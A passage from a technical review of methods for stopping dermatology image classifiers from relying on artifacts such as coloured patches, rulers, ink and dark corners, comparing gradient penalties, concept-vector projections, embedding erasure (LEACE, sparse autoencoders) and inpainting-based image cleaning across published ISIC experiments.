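Three corrections in a row did no measurable harm on the original images. In contrast, projecting out three directions at once ruined the diagnoses in the experiment by Bareeva and colleagues, although they used different CAVs and did not retrain the network.

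The penalty for ink also lowered patch relevance by more than ten points, before any penalty for patches was added. The network probably used some of the same features to detect both, such as an area of strong colour on skin. Correcting one artifact could therefore help with another, but it could equally weaken the network's response to colour that matters for classifying the lesion.

The correction aimed at ink hardly helped. Pasted ink lowered F1 by 12.6 points, and all three rounds of correction together recovered 0.7 points. In *Navigating Neural Space*, RR-ClArC recovered none of the accuracy lost to ink. Perhaps neither method can correct the classifier's reliance on ink, or perhaps most of the loss comes from ink covering the lesion, which no correction could undo.

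### Why RRR failed in one test and did best in another

In Rieger and colleagues' test, RRR lowered AUC on unpatched images from 0.87 to 0.75. They concluded that penalizing gradients makes it harder for the network to learn relevant features. A simpler explanation is that the network had not trained properly. Memory limits forced them to use batches of 16 images, and higher learning rates made the loss break down, so they settled on a rate of 10⁻⁵, a thousandth of the 0.01 they give for their skin network in general. They also say that these limits ruled out a wider search for good settings.

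*Reveal to Revise* tested RRR under much better conditions. It used RRR only to adjust a network that could already diagnose skin lesions, and it searched for a suitable λ.

Pahde and colleagues also changed the penalty. They describe RRR as penalizing the gradient of the diagnostic loss, which differs from the formula above. For a benign image in a two-class network, this gradient is *p* × ∂*z*/∂*x*ᵢ. If the network assigns a patched benign mole a malignancy probability of *p* = 0.01, the squared gradient shrinks by a factor of 10,000 and the penalty nearly disappears. They instead used the gradient of the predicted class's score, which does not shrink in this way. The reason they gave was that the gradients of deep networks vary a lot.

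Their version also penalizes the cosine between the mask and the absolute gradient rather than the gradient's size. Halving the gradients everywhere cuts the original penalty to a quarter but leaves the cosine unchanged, so the network can lower the cosine only by becoming less sensitive to the artifact relative to the rest of the image.

No experiment changed these factors one at a time, so we don't know which mattered most. The two studies also measured different things. Rieger and colleagues never pasted a patch into an image, so their test could have missed a benefit of RRR.

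### Masks that cover only what the network uses

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) extended this work to larger networks and other kinds of medical data. For ISIC 2019, they pasted a black circle, like the view through a microscope, into 20% of the melanoma images, and later into every test image. They corrected the networks for this circle, not for patches, rulers or ink. Each cell gives three percentages: accuracy on clean images, accuracy on images with the circle, and artifact relevance.

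| Network | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC | RRR, automatic mask | RRR, true mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 85 / 25 / 45 | 82 / 64 / 28 | 81 / 73 / 8 | 82 / 73 / 5 |
| ResNet50 | 87 / 28 / 55 | 86 / 76 / 42 | 87 / 43 / 54 | 84 / 51 / 53 |
| ViT-B-16 | 81 / 27 / 16 | 81 / 31 / 14 | – | 77 / 59 / 7 |

ViT-B-16 is a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides the image into small squares and relates them to one another. RRR worked best in this network and in VGG16, but RR-ClArC was far better than RRR in ResNet50. So the ranking from *Reveal to Revise* does not hold for every network.

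The automatic masks came from CAV heatmaps and matched the true masks poorly. In VGG16, the two shared at most 14% of their combined area, because the heatmaps highlighted only the edge of the circle. Yet RRR did just as well with these masks as with the true ones. A mask may only need to cover the pixels that the network uses, which can be far fewer than those a person would label as the artifact. In ResNet50, however, the true mask gave better accuracy on images with the circle and slightly worse accuracy on clean ones.

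### Masks from a vision-language model

Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, replaced the colour rule and the CAV with a general-purpose model that can read images and text. Their method has five steps:

1. Select the 1,024 training images on which the classifier is most confident, because shortcuts tend to make its answers confident.
2. Compute a heatmap for each image and group the pixels that support the answer into seven regions.
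3. Show GPT-4o the image and the regions, with a short description of what a benign or malignant lesion looks like, and ask what each region covers.
4. Have GPT-4o convert its comments into a yes or no for each region.
5. Fine-tune the classifier with RRR, using the rejected regions as the mask.

On skin images, GPT-4o rejected every region that missed the lesion, whether or not it contained a patch. The penalty therefore also covered surrounding skin, shadows and reflections. This could discourage shortcuts that nobody had listed, but the patch was already a known problem, since GPT-4o's instructions described adhesive bandages as misleading.

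The team trained a ResNet50 on 1,800 benign and 1,800 malignant ISIC images. Half of the benign images had patches, but only ten of the malignant ones did. In the test set, patches were equally common in both classes. Nauta and colleagues found no malignant images with patches in the archive, so the malignant examples used here were presumably made by pasting patches in.

The images fall into four groups, according to whether they are benign or malignant and whether they contain a patch. The team measured average accuracy across the groups and accuracy in the worst group. They compared their method with three that don't use heatmaps. Subsampling discards images to make all groups the same size. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to images that were difficult for a first network. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer on a small balanced set. The results are percentages averaged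 over seven runs.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 74.0 | 23.0 |
| Vision-language masks and RRR | 74.9 | 44.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 72.4 | 31.0 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 68.7 | 17.7 |
| Subsampling | 63.8 | 50.9 |

Koebler and colleagues nearly doubled accuracy in the worst group without lowering average accuracy. The uncorrected network was least accurate on malignant lesions with patches. If that was still the worst group after correction, the corrected network missed more than half of these cancers.

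Subsampling did better in the worst group, but its average score was ten points lower. That is unsurprising, because with only ten malignant patched images, equal groups would leave about 40 images to train on. A comparison with RRR using masks from colour segmentation would have been more useful, because it would have shown how much the vision-language model contributed. A newer model might well make better masks. In the team's similar test on knee X-rays, GPT-5 judged all the relevant regions correctly, compared with 87% for GPT-4o.

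### Does a better heatmap mean a better diagnosis?

Artifact relevance does not always fall when a correction makes a network less dependent on the artifact, and a network can still depend on the artifact after relevance falls. In *Reveal to Revise*, A-ClArC raised EfficientNet-B0's F1 on images with the text label from 38.8% to 72.4%, more than RRR did, while artifact relevance rose slightly. With the true mask for the black circle, RRR raised ResNet50's accuracy from 28% to 51% but left relevance almost unchanged. In VGG-16, RRR reduced the relevance of the text to 12%, but adding the text still halved F1.

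One reason may be that artifact relevance is measured as a share of the heatmap's total relevance. Suppose that a patch lowers the score by 2, while other parts of the image raise it by 7 and lower it by 7. If the heatmap counts positive and negative contributions equally, the patch has only 12.5% of the relevance (2/16). But the other contributions cancel out, so the patch alone determines the diagnosis.

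Another reason is that a network can learn to reduce its attention to the artifact in one kind of heatmap but not in others. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six correction methods on ISIC 2019 and examined each corrected network with three kinds of heatmap: input gradients; GradCAM, which highlights the areas of a convolutional layer that raise the score; and LIME, which hides pieces of the image and records how the answer changes. The table gives test accuracy and the average strength of each heatmap on the artifact, in per cent. "RRR-G" is a version of RRR that penalizes GradCAM heatmaps instead of gradients.

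| Correction | Test accuracy | Gradient | GradCAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| RRR | 88.1 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| RRR-G | 88.4 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |
| CDEP | 87.9 | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 |

RRR-G, which uses GradCAM heatmaps in training, almost erased the artifact from those heatmaps, but LIME still showed that the artifact had a substantial effect. CDEP greatly improved the GradCAM results but slightly worsened the LIME results. Rieger and colleagues used GradCAM heatmaps to illustrate CDEP's success, so they may have overstated it.

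None of the six methods improved test accuracy, but Friedrich and colleagues take the better heatmaps as proof that the methods are useful. The accuracy figures can't confirm or refute this claim, because the test images presumably contain the same link between patches and benign moles as the training images.

Rieger and colleagues also tested whether the masks had to be correct. On the digits with grey squares, CDEP raised accuracy by 18.2 points with correct masks and 17.8 with arbitrary ones, while RRR raised it by 19.9 and 3.3 points respectively. CDEP's improvement on those digits therefore depended little on whether the masks were correct. The researchers did not run this control on skin images, so the small gain in AUC there might also be a general effect of the extra penalty.

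In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) used RRR and several other methods to train networks to use only the region that an expert had marked. They then tested the networks on images where a misleading cue no longer predicted the answer. On artificial images of crosses, networks whose heatmaps matched the marked region also generalized better. On real medical images, where the cue was the hospital or the angle of the picture, the methods often helped, but better heatmaps were not strongly linked to better performance.

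One network was an exception even on the artificial images. It trained on pictures with the pixels outside the crosses shuffled, so it could not learn the misleading cue, a box in the corner. It generalized well, but its heatmaps still highlighted the box. In the hospital task, the cue may not have had a location, since scanners can differ in brightness or contrast across the whole picture. The camera that photographed the SONIC children could also have left a cue across the whole picture, which a mask around a patch would not cover.

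Heatmaps are more useful for finding the next shortcut. After Friedrich and colleagues used RRR against the patches, they noticed in a heatmap the dark corners of the image, which they hadn't known were a problem.

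## Can artifacts be removed from a frozen foundation model's embedding?

Many newer systems skip most of the training described so far. They use a foundation model, a large network already trained on millions of images, to turn each photograph into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers keep this network frozen and train only a small linear classifier on the embeddings. BiomedCLIP, for example, was trained on 15 million image-text pairs from scientific papers and produces embeddings of 512 numbers.

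Projection suits a frozen foundation model better than an ordinary network. In an ordinary network, P-ClArC's projection gives the later layers values they weren't trained on. Here, only a linear classifier follows the embedding, and researchers can train it after removing the artifact, so any harm must come from information that the removal destroyed. The linear classifier also can't learn to use a patch if the embeddings contain no linear trace of it.

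### Removing every linear trace

Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP) repeats the projection until a new linear classifier does no better than guessing at detecting the artifact. In each round, researchers train a linear classifier to detect the artifact in the current embeddings, then project out the direction of its weights, which removes one dimension.

In the earlier example with bright skin, projecting out the best detector's direction left 64% of the patch's effect, so INLP needs a second round. But the activation had only two numbers, so the second round removes the one remaining direction and leaves nothing. An embedding with 512 numbers can lose more directions and still be useful, but INLP still removes whole dimensions to get rid of one artifact.

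Least-squares Concept Erasure (LEACE) reaches the same goal in one step. Let δ be the mean embedding with the artifact minus the mean without it, μ the mean of all embeddings, and Σ their covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary together. For a single artifact, LEACE replaces each embedding *a* with

*a*′ = *a* − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(*a* − μ)] / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The fraction estimates how much of the artifact the image contains, and the formula subtracts that amount of δ. LEACE therefore measures the artifact along Σ⁻¹δ, which discounts other sources of variation as a good detector does, and subtracts along δ, the pattern CAV. P-ClArC has to use the same direction for measuring and subtracting.

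In the example, LEACE measures the patch with the detector's weights, (1, −0.83), and changes only the first number, which a patch raises. This removes the patch's effect entirely, as P-ClArC does with the pattern CAV. But LEACE moves clean images less, by a standard deviation of 0.43 compared with 0.77 for P-ClArC, because it keeps the part of the first number that brightness explains.

After LEACE, images with and without the artifact have the same mean embedding, so any linear score has the same average in both groups. With the usual convex training losses, a group's average loss is never lower than the loss at its average score. Therefore, no linear artifact detector can have a lower average loss than the best detector that gives every image the same score. Among all linear edits (with a constant shift allowed) that make the two group means equal, LEACE changes the embeddings least, measured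 by mean squared distance.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers and images like those used to fit the formula. It also concerns averages, so LEACE can miss effects that cancel out. If green patches moved the embedding one way and orange patches the opposite way, δ could be close to zero, and LEACE would remove very little even though each patch might still change a diagnosis. Labelling the colours separately would fix this. With several labels, LEACE rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out all the artifact directions together, and undoes the rescaling.

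### Why erasure also removes evidence about the lesion

If every benign image had a patch and no malignant image did, the patch label would determine the diagnosis, so erasing the patch information from the embedding would also erase the diagnosis. No linear classifier could then tell malignant from benign images, however clearly the original embedding represented the lesion.

The same thing happens to a smaller degree in the ISIC images. After LEACE, any linear score is uncorrelated with the artifact label, so it can't explain the part of the diagnosis that the label predicts. If the correlation between artifact and diagnosis is *r*, that part is *r*² of the diagnosis's variance. Nauta and colleagues' patch counts give *r* ≈ −0.30, so even an embedding that contained the diagnosis perfectly would lose 9% of that variance. Rane and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 between rulers and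 melanoma in ISIC 2019, which gives a loss of about 3%. A real embedding can lose more or less than this, depending on how much its representations of lesions and artifacts overlap.

The loss also makes patched moles score too high. In the data of Nauta and colleagues, all the images with a patch are benign, while 19.5% of the images without one are malignant. LEACE forces both groups to have the same average score, so patched moles must on average score higher than benign moles without a patch, by 19.5% of the average gap between those moles and cancers. Patched moles should score lower, since they are mostly easy cases from children.

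Researchers can avoid most of this by fitting the formula only to benign images, which include thousands with and without patches. The patch label then can't correlate with the diagnosis. But it still correlates with childhood and with one camera, so LEACE would also erase the linear traces of youth that separate the two groups. Erasing traces of the camera is desirable, but signs of youth are legitimate evidence that a mole is benign, and some of that evidence would be lost. Pasting patches into clean images would avoid both problems, provided that pasted patches change the embedding in the same way as real ones.

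### Projection on skin images

No published study appears to have erased an artifact direction from a dermatology foundation model's embedding and reported melanoma sensitivity. The closest experiment is in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026) tested BiomedCLIP, a general medical model, on ISIC images without training a classifier. BiomedCLIP can also embed text, so they embedded a short description of each diagnosis and chose the one closest to the image. This rule is still linear, with weights that come from the embeddings of the descriptions.

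Their method, DIAL, has three steps:

1. It flags images that lie far from the average embedding of their predicted diagnosis or disagree with their nearest neighbours, because shortcuts may have misled the model on these.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. DIAL picks the features that are more active when the artifact seems to be present and that point in a similar direction to its text description.
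3. It projects the chosen features out of the flagged embeddings, fully or in part.

The team divided the images by diagnosis and artifact, and reported accuracy over all images and in the worst group. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 70.2 | 42.2 |
| Orth-Cali | 72.5 | 21.4 |
| DIAL | 70.7 | 68.4 |
| DIAL+, which finds the artifact itself | 68.9 | 65.5 |

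Orth-Cali, an older method, also uses a projection, but it halved accuracy in the worst group while slightly raising the average. So projection can help or harm on the same dataset and embedding, depending on which directions it removes and which images it corrects. DIAL corrects only the flagged images, but the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from this. Correcting only flagged images also prevented most of the damage in the work by Bareeva and colleagues.

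The table doesn't give sensitivity, but its group accuracies set a lower limit on it. Each group contains a single diagnosis, so accuracy in a malignant group is the sensitivity for that group. With DIAL, accuracy was at least 68.4% in every group, so sensitivity and specificity must both be at least that high. That improves on a worst-group accuracy of 42.2%, but the model could still miss nearly a third of the cancers.

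In *DermFM-Zero*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a foundation model on more than four million items of dermatological data, then used a sparse autoencoder to split its embeddings into features. A linear classifier using these features distinguished melanoma from moles with an AUC of 0.939, slightly below the 0.947 achieved with the original embeddings.

For each artifact, the team suppressed the five features that it activated most. They tested this on ISIC images with rulers (500 images), purple ink (246) or hair (649). AUC rose by 12% to 38%, depending on the artifact, without retraining. The team also compared their model with two earlier dermatology models, MONET and PanDerm, but only on other tasks.

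These gains are hard to interpret because every image in the ruler set has a ruler, and AUC wouldn't change if the rulers shifted all the scores equally. The ruler features must therefore have varied between images in a way that misled the classifier, perhaps because some rulers are more prominent or because the features also respond to something else. The team also reports no AUC for artifact-free images after suppression, so whether it makes diagnosis less accurate on those images is unknown.

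Suppressing a few features may also leave part of the artifact in place. In three of their other image collections, all nonmedical, Yalavarthi and colleagues found that projecting features out worked much better than setting them to zero. They suggest that zeroing leaves behind related features that nobody has identified.

### When one direction is not enough

Projecting out a misleading feature can also leave much of a classifier's error in place. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to correct a linear classifier on a frozen embedding, using synthetic squares and celebrity portraits. One projected out the direction of the misleading feature and retrained the classifier. The other kept the embedding and retrained on extra images in which only the misleading feature had changed. Projection removed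 53.4% of the classifier's remaining error on the squares and 22.6% on the portraits, while the extra images removed 84.7% and 70.6%.

The team's explanation is that a foundation model spreads a concept over several redundant directions. If a patch raises two numbers in the embedding by 1 and researchers project out only the first, a retrained classifier can still use the second. The extra images teach the classifier to ignore the feature wherever the embedding represents it.

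LEACE should handle redundancy better than a single projection, because δ includes the shift in both numbers. But the misleading feature here matched the label in 98% of the training images, a correlation of about 0.96 if both are evenly split, so LEACE fitted to those images would remove at least 92% of what a perfect embedding contained about the label. LEACE looks more promising than this comparison suggests for patches in ISIC, where the correlation is much weaker, but nobody seems to have tried it.

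### Finding the patches without being told

Erasure works only on artifacts that someone has identified. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses a foundation model to look for them inside another network. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the image crops that activate it most, embeds them with a model that also embeds text, and compares their average embedding with those of written descriptions. A separate score measures how much the neuron contributes to a diagnosis. On ISIC images, this audit found neurons that respond to a scale bar, a blue band-aid (the coloured patch) and red skin. The audit itself doesn't correct the network.

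Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, went on to make a correction. They started with a model that describes images in words and trained it on unlabelled photographs of plants and animals to write descriptions that match one picture better than others. When they applied it to 29,967 ISIC images, it produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although they had given it no information about patches.

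The team used a frozen model, CLIP, to measure how well each of these phrases matched an image, then trained a linear classifier to diagnose lesions from these scores. To correct the classifier, they removed 6,463 training images that matched the patch phrases and retrained it.

They then pasted patches into malignant test images that the classifier had got right. With the patches added, it misclassified 74.9% of these images before the correction and 59.9% afterwards, so most of the problem remained.

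This may be partly because the filter missed some patches. It had a precision of 95.5% and found 83.4% of the affected images. If both figures refer to the training set, about 1,200 images with patches stayed in it, presumably all benign. But even a perfect filter might not have been enough. When Nauta and colleagues retrained their network without any patched images, pasting in a patch still flipped the prediction for a third of the malignant images. Filtering removes the incentive to learn from the patch but leaves it encoded in the embedding. Here the classifier's inputs even included each image's match with "green circular patch", and the team kept the same inputs when they retrained it. Dropping those that described the patch would have been a crude form of erasure and an easy further test.

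The drop of 15 points is also uncertain, because the two rates cover different images. Xiang and colleagues calculated each classifier's rate only over the cancers it had recognised without a patch. If the corrected classifier recognised fewer cancers without a patch, and those it lost were mainly borderline cases, its error rate could fall even if it relied on patches as much as before. Sensitivity on the original images would settle this, but the team doesn't report it.

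The phrases came from unlabelled images, but the researchers used labels to choose which groups of phrases to filter on, by checking how well each group identified images from SONIC, the study of children's moles. Anyone who has labels showing which images came from SONIC can remove those images directly. A comparison with that simpler correction would show what the phrases add.

### Rulers and a small trainable layer

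Researchers can also train a small network between the frozen embedding and the linear classifier. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) did this for rulers in ISIC 2020, again with BiomedCLIP. The network learns to give similar outputs for images with the same diagnosis. Training puts the most weight on pairs from the same patient in which only one image has a ruler, which pushes the network to ignore rulers.

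This requires a ruler label for every training image. The team annotated 40 images, ten for each combination of diagnosis and ruler presence, and computed one average embedding for the images with a ruler and another for those without. Every other training image got the label of the closer average. Balancing the diagnoses keeps the difference between the two averages from also reflecting diagnosis, the problem described above for LEACE. Achieving the same balance for patches would require pasting them into malignant images.

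The estimated labels were only moderately accurate, with an AUC of 80.9%. The method found 4,357 images with rulers in the training and validation data, compared with 3,378 in the existing annotations. Label errors can undo the method's benefit. When the researchers deliberately corrupted 20% of the estimated labels, accuracy in the worst group fell from 65.0% to 54.7%, below that of a simple weighted classifier.

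The table compares the method with that classifier and others. All figures are percentages, and the groups combine diagnosis and ruler.

| Method | Worst group | Average accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.0 | 98.2 | 86.3 |
| Linear classifier, groups weighted equally | 58.6 | 74.8 | 83.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 51.0 | 91.4 | 87.2 |
| SpurCon | 65.0 | 80.3 | 84.8 |

The ordinary classifier almost certainly called every lesion benign because cancers are so rare in the data, so its zero in the first row is not evidence of a ruler shortcut. Of the 6,345 test images, 6,230 (98.2%) are benign. The classifier's AUC is higher than SpurCon's, so it ranked the lesions slightly better, and a lower decision threshold would have given it some sensitivity.

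The weighted classifier is a fairer comparison. Its worst-group accuracy was 58.6%. That group must have been benign lesions with a ruler, because 366 correct out of 625 gives 58.6%, and no other group fits both this figure and the average. The classifier labeled many of these lesions malignant, as we would expect from a network that associates rulers with cancer. SpurCon's worst-group accuracy was about six points higher, with a standard deviation of 3.8 over five runs.

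As with DIAL, the worst group's accuracy sets a lower limit on sensitivity. On average over the five runs, SpurCon must have recognised at least 65% of the malignant lesions, both with and without a ruler. But the test set has only 27 malignant lesions with a ruler, so each one accounts for 3.7 points of that group's sensitivity.

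## Is it better to remove the artifacts from the images?

All of these methods leave the artifacts in the images and try to make the network ignore them. Researchers can instead clean the training images and train as usual. Cleaning needs no CAV or λ and works with any classifier, so a correction inside the network is worthwhile only if it does better. The crudest way to clean is to drop the affected images, which did almost as well as CDEP when Rieger and colleagues tried it with patches. But dropping every image with a ruler or dark corners would also discard many melanomas, so researchers can paint over the artifacts to keep those lesions in the training set.

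### Filling in the patches

Nauta and colleagues had used inpainting to measure how much their VGG16 network relied on patches. They then used it to correct the network, in five steps:

1. **Mask the patch.** They reused the masks that Rieger and colleagues had made by colour segmentation.
2. **Widen the mask.** Some masks missed the edge of the patch. An inpainting network that sees a green rim may continue the green inwards and restore the patch, so they extended each mask by about four pixels on every side.
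3. **Fill the hole.** They took an inpainting network trained on celebrity faces and trained it further on skin images without patches, with random ellipses cut out near the edges. It never saw a patch, so it learned to paint only skin.
4. **Check the fill.** They filled random ellipses in patch-free test images to see whether this alone changed the diagnosis.
5. **Retrain.** They trained a new classifier on the same images with every patch filled in.

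The table compares the two classifiers at a threshold of 0.4.

| Test images | Measure | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Sensitivity | 0.902 | 0.868 |
| All | Specificity | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| Benign, never had a patch | Specificity | 0.537 | 0.586 |
| Benign, patch filled in | Specificity | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Malignant, before pasting | Sensitivity | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | Sensitivity | 0.191 | 0.512 |
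| Malignant, random area filled | Sensitivity | 0.870 | 0.793 |
| Benign without patch, random area filled | Specificity | 0.559 | 0.632 |

Removing a patch from a benign image now changed the predicted probability by only 0.044 on average, and 0.6% of these images crossed the threshold, compared with 21.1% before.

Retraining reduced the more dangerous error but did not eliminate it. A pasted patch lowered the original network's sensitivity by 0.695 and the retrained network's by 0.327, so the loss fell by a little over half. In *Navigating Neural Space*, RR-ClArC also recovered about half of what VGG16 had lost to patches, but that test measured accuracy over eight diagnoses, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

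Filling the area of a pasted patch avoided the large drops in probability, so a clinic could prevent much of the remaining damage by cleaning its images before diagnosis. This would work only if the software found every patch.

Retraining also made the network miss about 17 more of the 492 cancers in the test set, while its specificity rose. Raising the original network's threshold slightly could have had the same effect. The team reports no AUC for the retrained network, so we can't tell whether it became better or worse at separating cancers from moles.

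A subtler problem is that all the filled training images were benign, so the network could have learned to treat traces of the fill as a sign of a benign lesion, as it had with the patches. Nauta and colleagues saw little evidence of this, but their check gives some reason for doubt. Filling a random area made the original network miss 16 more cancers and the retrained one 37 more, though this may be because the retrained network had more cancers close to the threshold. Filling random areas in malignant training images too would remove the link between fill and diagnosis, and the team suggests something similar if the problem arises.

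The fill can't explain why the retrained network recognised 99.3% of the formerly patched moles as benign, though. Random fills raised its specificity on other benign images only from 0.586 to 0.632. Most of the difference between the two groups probably comes from other features that distinguish the SONIC pictures, which a network is more likely to learn once the patch is gone.

### Dark corners: remove them or add them?

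Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) compared removing dark corners from images with adding them to the training images. They trained a network to recognise melanoma on 5,512 images without dark corners and tested it on 4,124 images with them. To remove the corners, they used two older inpainting algorithms, Navier–Stokes and Telea, which extend nearby colours into the removed area. To add them, they drew artificial corners with hard or soft edges on the training images.

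The results for large corners, from 423 melanomas and 423 other lesions, were:

| Correction | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Filled (Navier–Stokes) | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Filled (Telea) | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Hard-edged corners in training | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Soft-edged corners in training | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Hard-edged corners in training, then Telea | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

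The uncorrected network classified nearly every image as melanoma. It couldn't have learned this as a shortcut, because it had never been trained on images with dark corners. It may have processed the black areas as if they were dark pigment. Unfamiliarity may also explain why Nauta and colleagues' retrained network still reacted to patches.

Filling the large corners raised the AUC, which means the classifier ranked the lesions better. At the same threshold, however, Telea prevented about 207 false alarms but caused about 114 more missed melanomas. Anyone who cleans images for an existing classifier therefore has to choose a new threshold.

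For small corners, filling lowered AUC from 0.63 to 0.62, while training with hard-edged corners raised it to 0.67. Pewton and colleagues recommend more work on adding corners instead of removing them. Their results support this for small and medium corners, but for large ones filling gave the higher AUC. Researchers could also try pasting patches beside both melanomas and moles in the training images.

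The same cleaning can also help one network and harm another. In *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*, Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021) cropped the black corners from images taken at a Portuguese hospital. They tested networks trained on HAM10000, a collection from Austria and Australia included in ISIC 2019, and others trained on ISIC 2017. The figures are percentages before and after cropping, averaged over five networks.

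| Training images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 95.5 → 93.5 | 30.9 → 65.8 |
| ISIC 2017 | 82.0 → 67.5 | 85.4 → 89.4 |

Cropping clearly helped the first group. The second group already had few false alarms, and cropping mainly made it miss more melanomas. Maron and colleagues suspect that both groups had learned to associate black corners with melanoma but gave them different weight. Cropping also changes the resolution and can cut off part of a lesion, so the corners may not fully explain the results.

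### Masks for hair, rulers and ink

Wegley and colleagues released artifact masks for ISIC 2019 but no cleaned images, so users still have to choose how to fill in the masked areas. The masks cover hair, rulers, ink and dark corners, but not coloured patches. Hair and rulers share a mask, so anyone who wants to remove only the rulers has to separate them first.

The annotators corrected hair and ruler masks produced by ChimeraNet, a segmentation network. In an earlier test on HAM10000, ChimeraNet labelled 98.23% of pixels correctly, but its Jaccard index (the area two masks share divided by the area they cover together) was only 0.65. Accuracy was high partly because most pixels contain no hair, and even a small error at the edge matters for something as thin as a hair or a ruler tick. Leftover edges could reveal where a ruler was filled in, just as a coloured rim can reveal a patch.

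Wegley and colleagues do not report training or testing a classifier on images cleaned with these masks, and nobody else seems to have published such a test. We therefore do not know whether the masks improve diagnosis.

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) presents a newer method that can remove rulers without hand-drawn masks. The method trains a classifier to detect the ruler, then adds noise to the photograph and removes the noise in small steps. At each step, the classifier's gradient steers the image towards one without a ruler. The method then compares the result with the original photograph, keeps the changes in the areas that differ most and restores the original everywhere else. The paper uses the edited images to test classifiers for shortcuts. Retraining classifiers on these images would be an obvious next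 step.

### Suppressing rulers in one corner

*CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) uses a fixed rule for rulers in HAM10000, where they often appear in the upper right. Its pipeline computes two heatmaps for each training image and sets both to zero in the upper-right corner, across 30% of the frame's height and 40% of its width, or 12% of its area. The ruler remains in the photograph at this stage. The pipeline then combines the heatmaps into a mask of the lesion and copies the lesion onto artificial skin in one of six tones, which removes the ruler and everything else outside the mask.

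The rule can fail in two ways. If a ruler lies outside the blanked corner, the heatmaps may highlight it, and the mask can then include it as part of the lesion. A later step discards the mask's outer margin, which should remove many rulers at the edge, but not one that reaches further in. The pipeline may also paint over part of a lesion that extends into the blanked corner. Attia and Mukherjee say their settings are specific to HAM10000.

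Even on HAM10000, the masks only roughly match dermatologists' outlines. Their average Jaccard index was 0.42, compared with 0.55 for a simple brightness threshold. Some repainted melanomas must therefore be missing part of the lesion or include skin that should have been removed.

The retrained network was about as accurate on ordinary test images as a network trained only on the originals (83.6% compared with 84.8%). When the team put the test lesions on artificial skin, the retrained network did better, with an average of 81.5% over five runs compared with 74.5%. This test favours the retrained network, which had trained on the same kind of artificial skin. It also doesn't show whether the network stopped using rulers, because nobody added or removed a ruler while leaving the rest of the image unchanged. The training set also still included the original images with their rulers.

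An earlier version of the pipeline used a single flat colour for the background. The network trained with it was 78.7% accurate on ordinary images but only 56.4% accurate on lesions with artificial skin, where guessing would give 50%. Attia and Mukherjee conclude that the flat colour had become a new shortcut. The earlier versions apparently did not repaint both classes equally, so the network may have learned to predict the diagnosis from the colour. Nauta and colleagues' network could have used the filled areas in the same way.

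### What cleaning leaves behind

Ink is the hardest of the three artifacts to remove. Wegley and colleagues found it on lesions as well as on skin and hair. Cropping to the lesion worked well in Winkler's experiment, but it can't remove ink on the lesion itself, and filling in that ink would mean guessing the pigment underneath. An inpainting network trained to paint ordinary skin could erase the irregular border that makes a lesion suspicious. Nauta and colleagues often found that when a random fill caused a large drop in the predicted probability of cancer, it covered part of the lesion. Since ink is rare in ISIC 2019, it may be safer to leave out the images where it touches the lesion.

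Removing everything except the lesion doesn't guarantee an artifact-free image either. Maron and colleagues also trained networks on lesions that a segmentation network had cut out. For the networks trained on ISIC 2017, specificity on the Portuguese images was 82.4% with automatic masks but 63.2% with a dermatologist's masks, while sensitivity hardly changed. The dermatologist's outlines should have been at least as good, so the classifiers had probably adapted to the edges that the segmentation network produces.

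The background also contains more than identifiable artifacts. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images. AUC fell from 0.863 to 0.815 on ISIC images and from 0.835 to 0.771 on the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy. If the background had contained only shortcuts peculiar to ISIC, the Atlas score should not have fallen. The surrounding skin may provide real evidence, the two collections may share some shortcuts, or the automatic masks for the Atlas may have cut into lesions.

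The team also labelled seven artifacts by hand and found only modest correlations with the diagnosis. They think subtle differences in equipment or procedure are a more likely source of bias. Pewton and colleagues found a possible example. When they raised the contrast of dark corners, they saw faint patterns that were invisible in the original pictures and probably come from the dermoscope's lamps. Filling the corners would remove these patterns but would not change how the device renders the lesion's colours and sharpness.

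### How much work does it take?

A CAV needs only a yes-or-no label for each image, and a few hundred images may be enough, while cleaning requires the artifact's position in every affected image. Wegley and colleagues' annotators traced ink in 621 images and fitted a circle to the clear area in 9,187 images with dark corners. If a yes-or-no label takes five seconds and a circle takes one minute, labelling 400 images for a CAV would take about half an hour and drawing the circles about 153 hours, not counting the time to check them.

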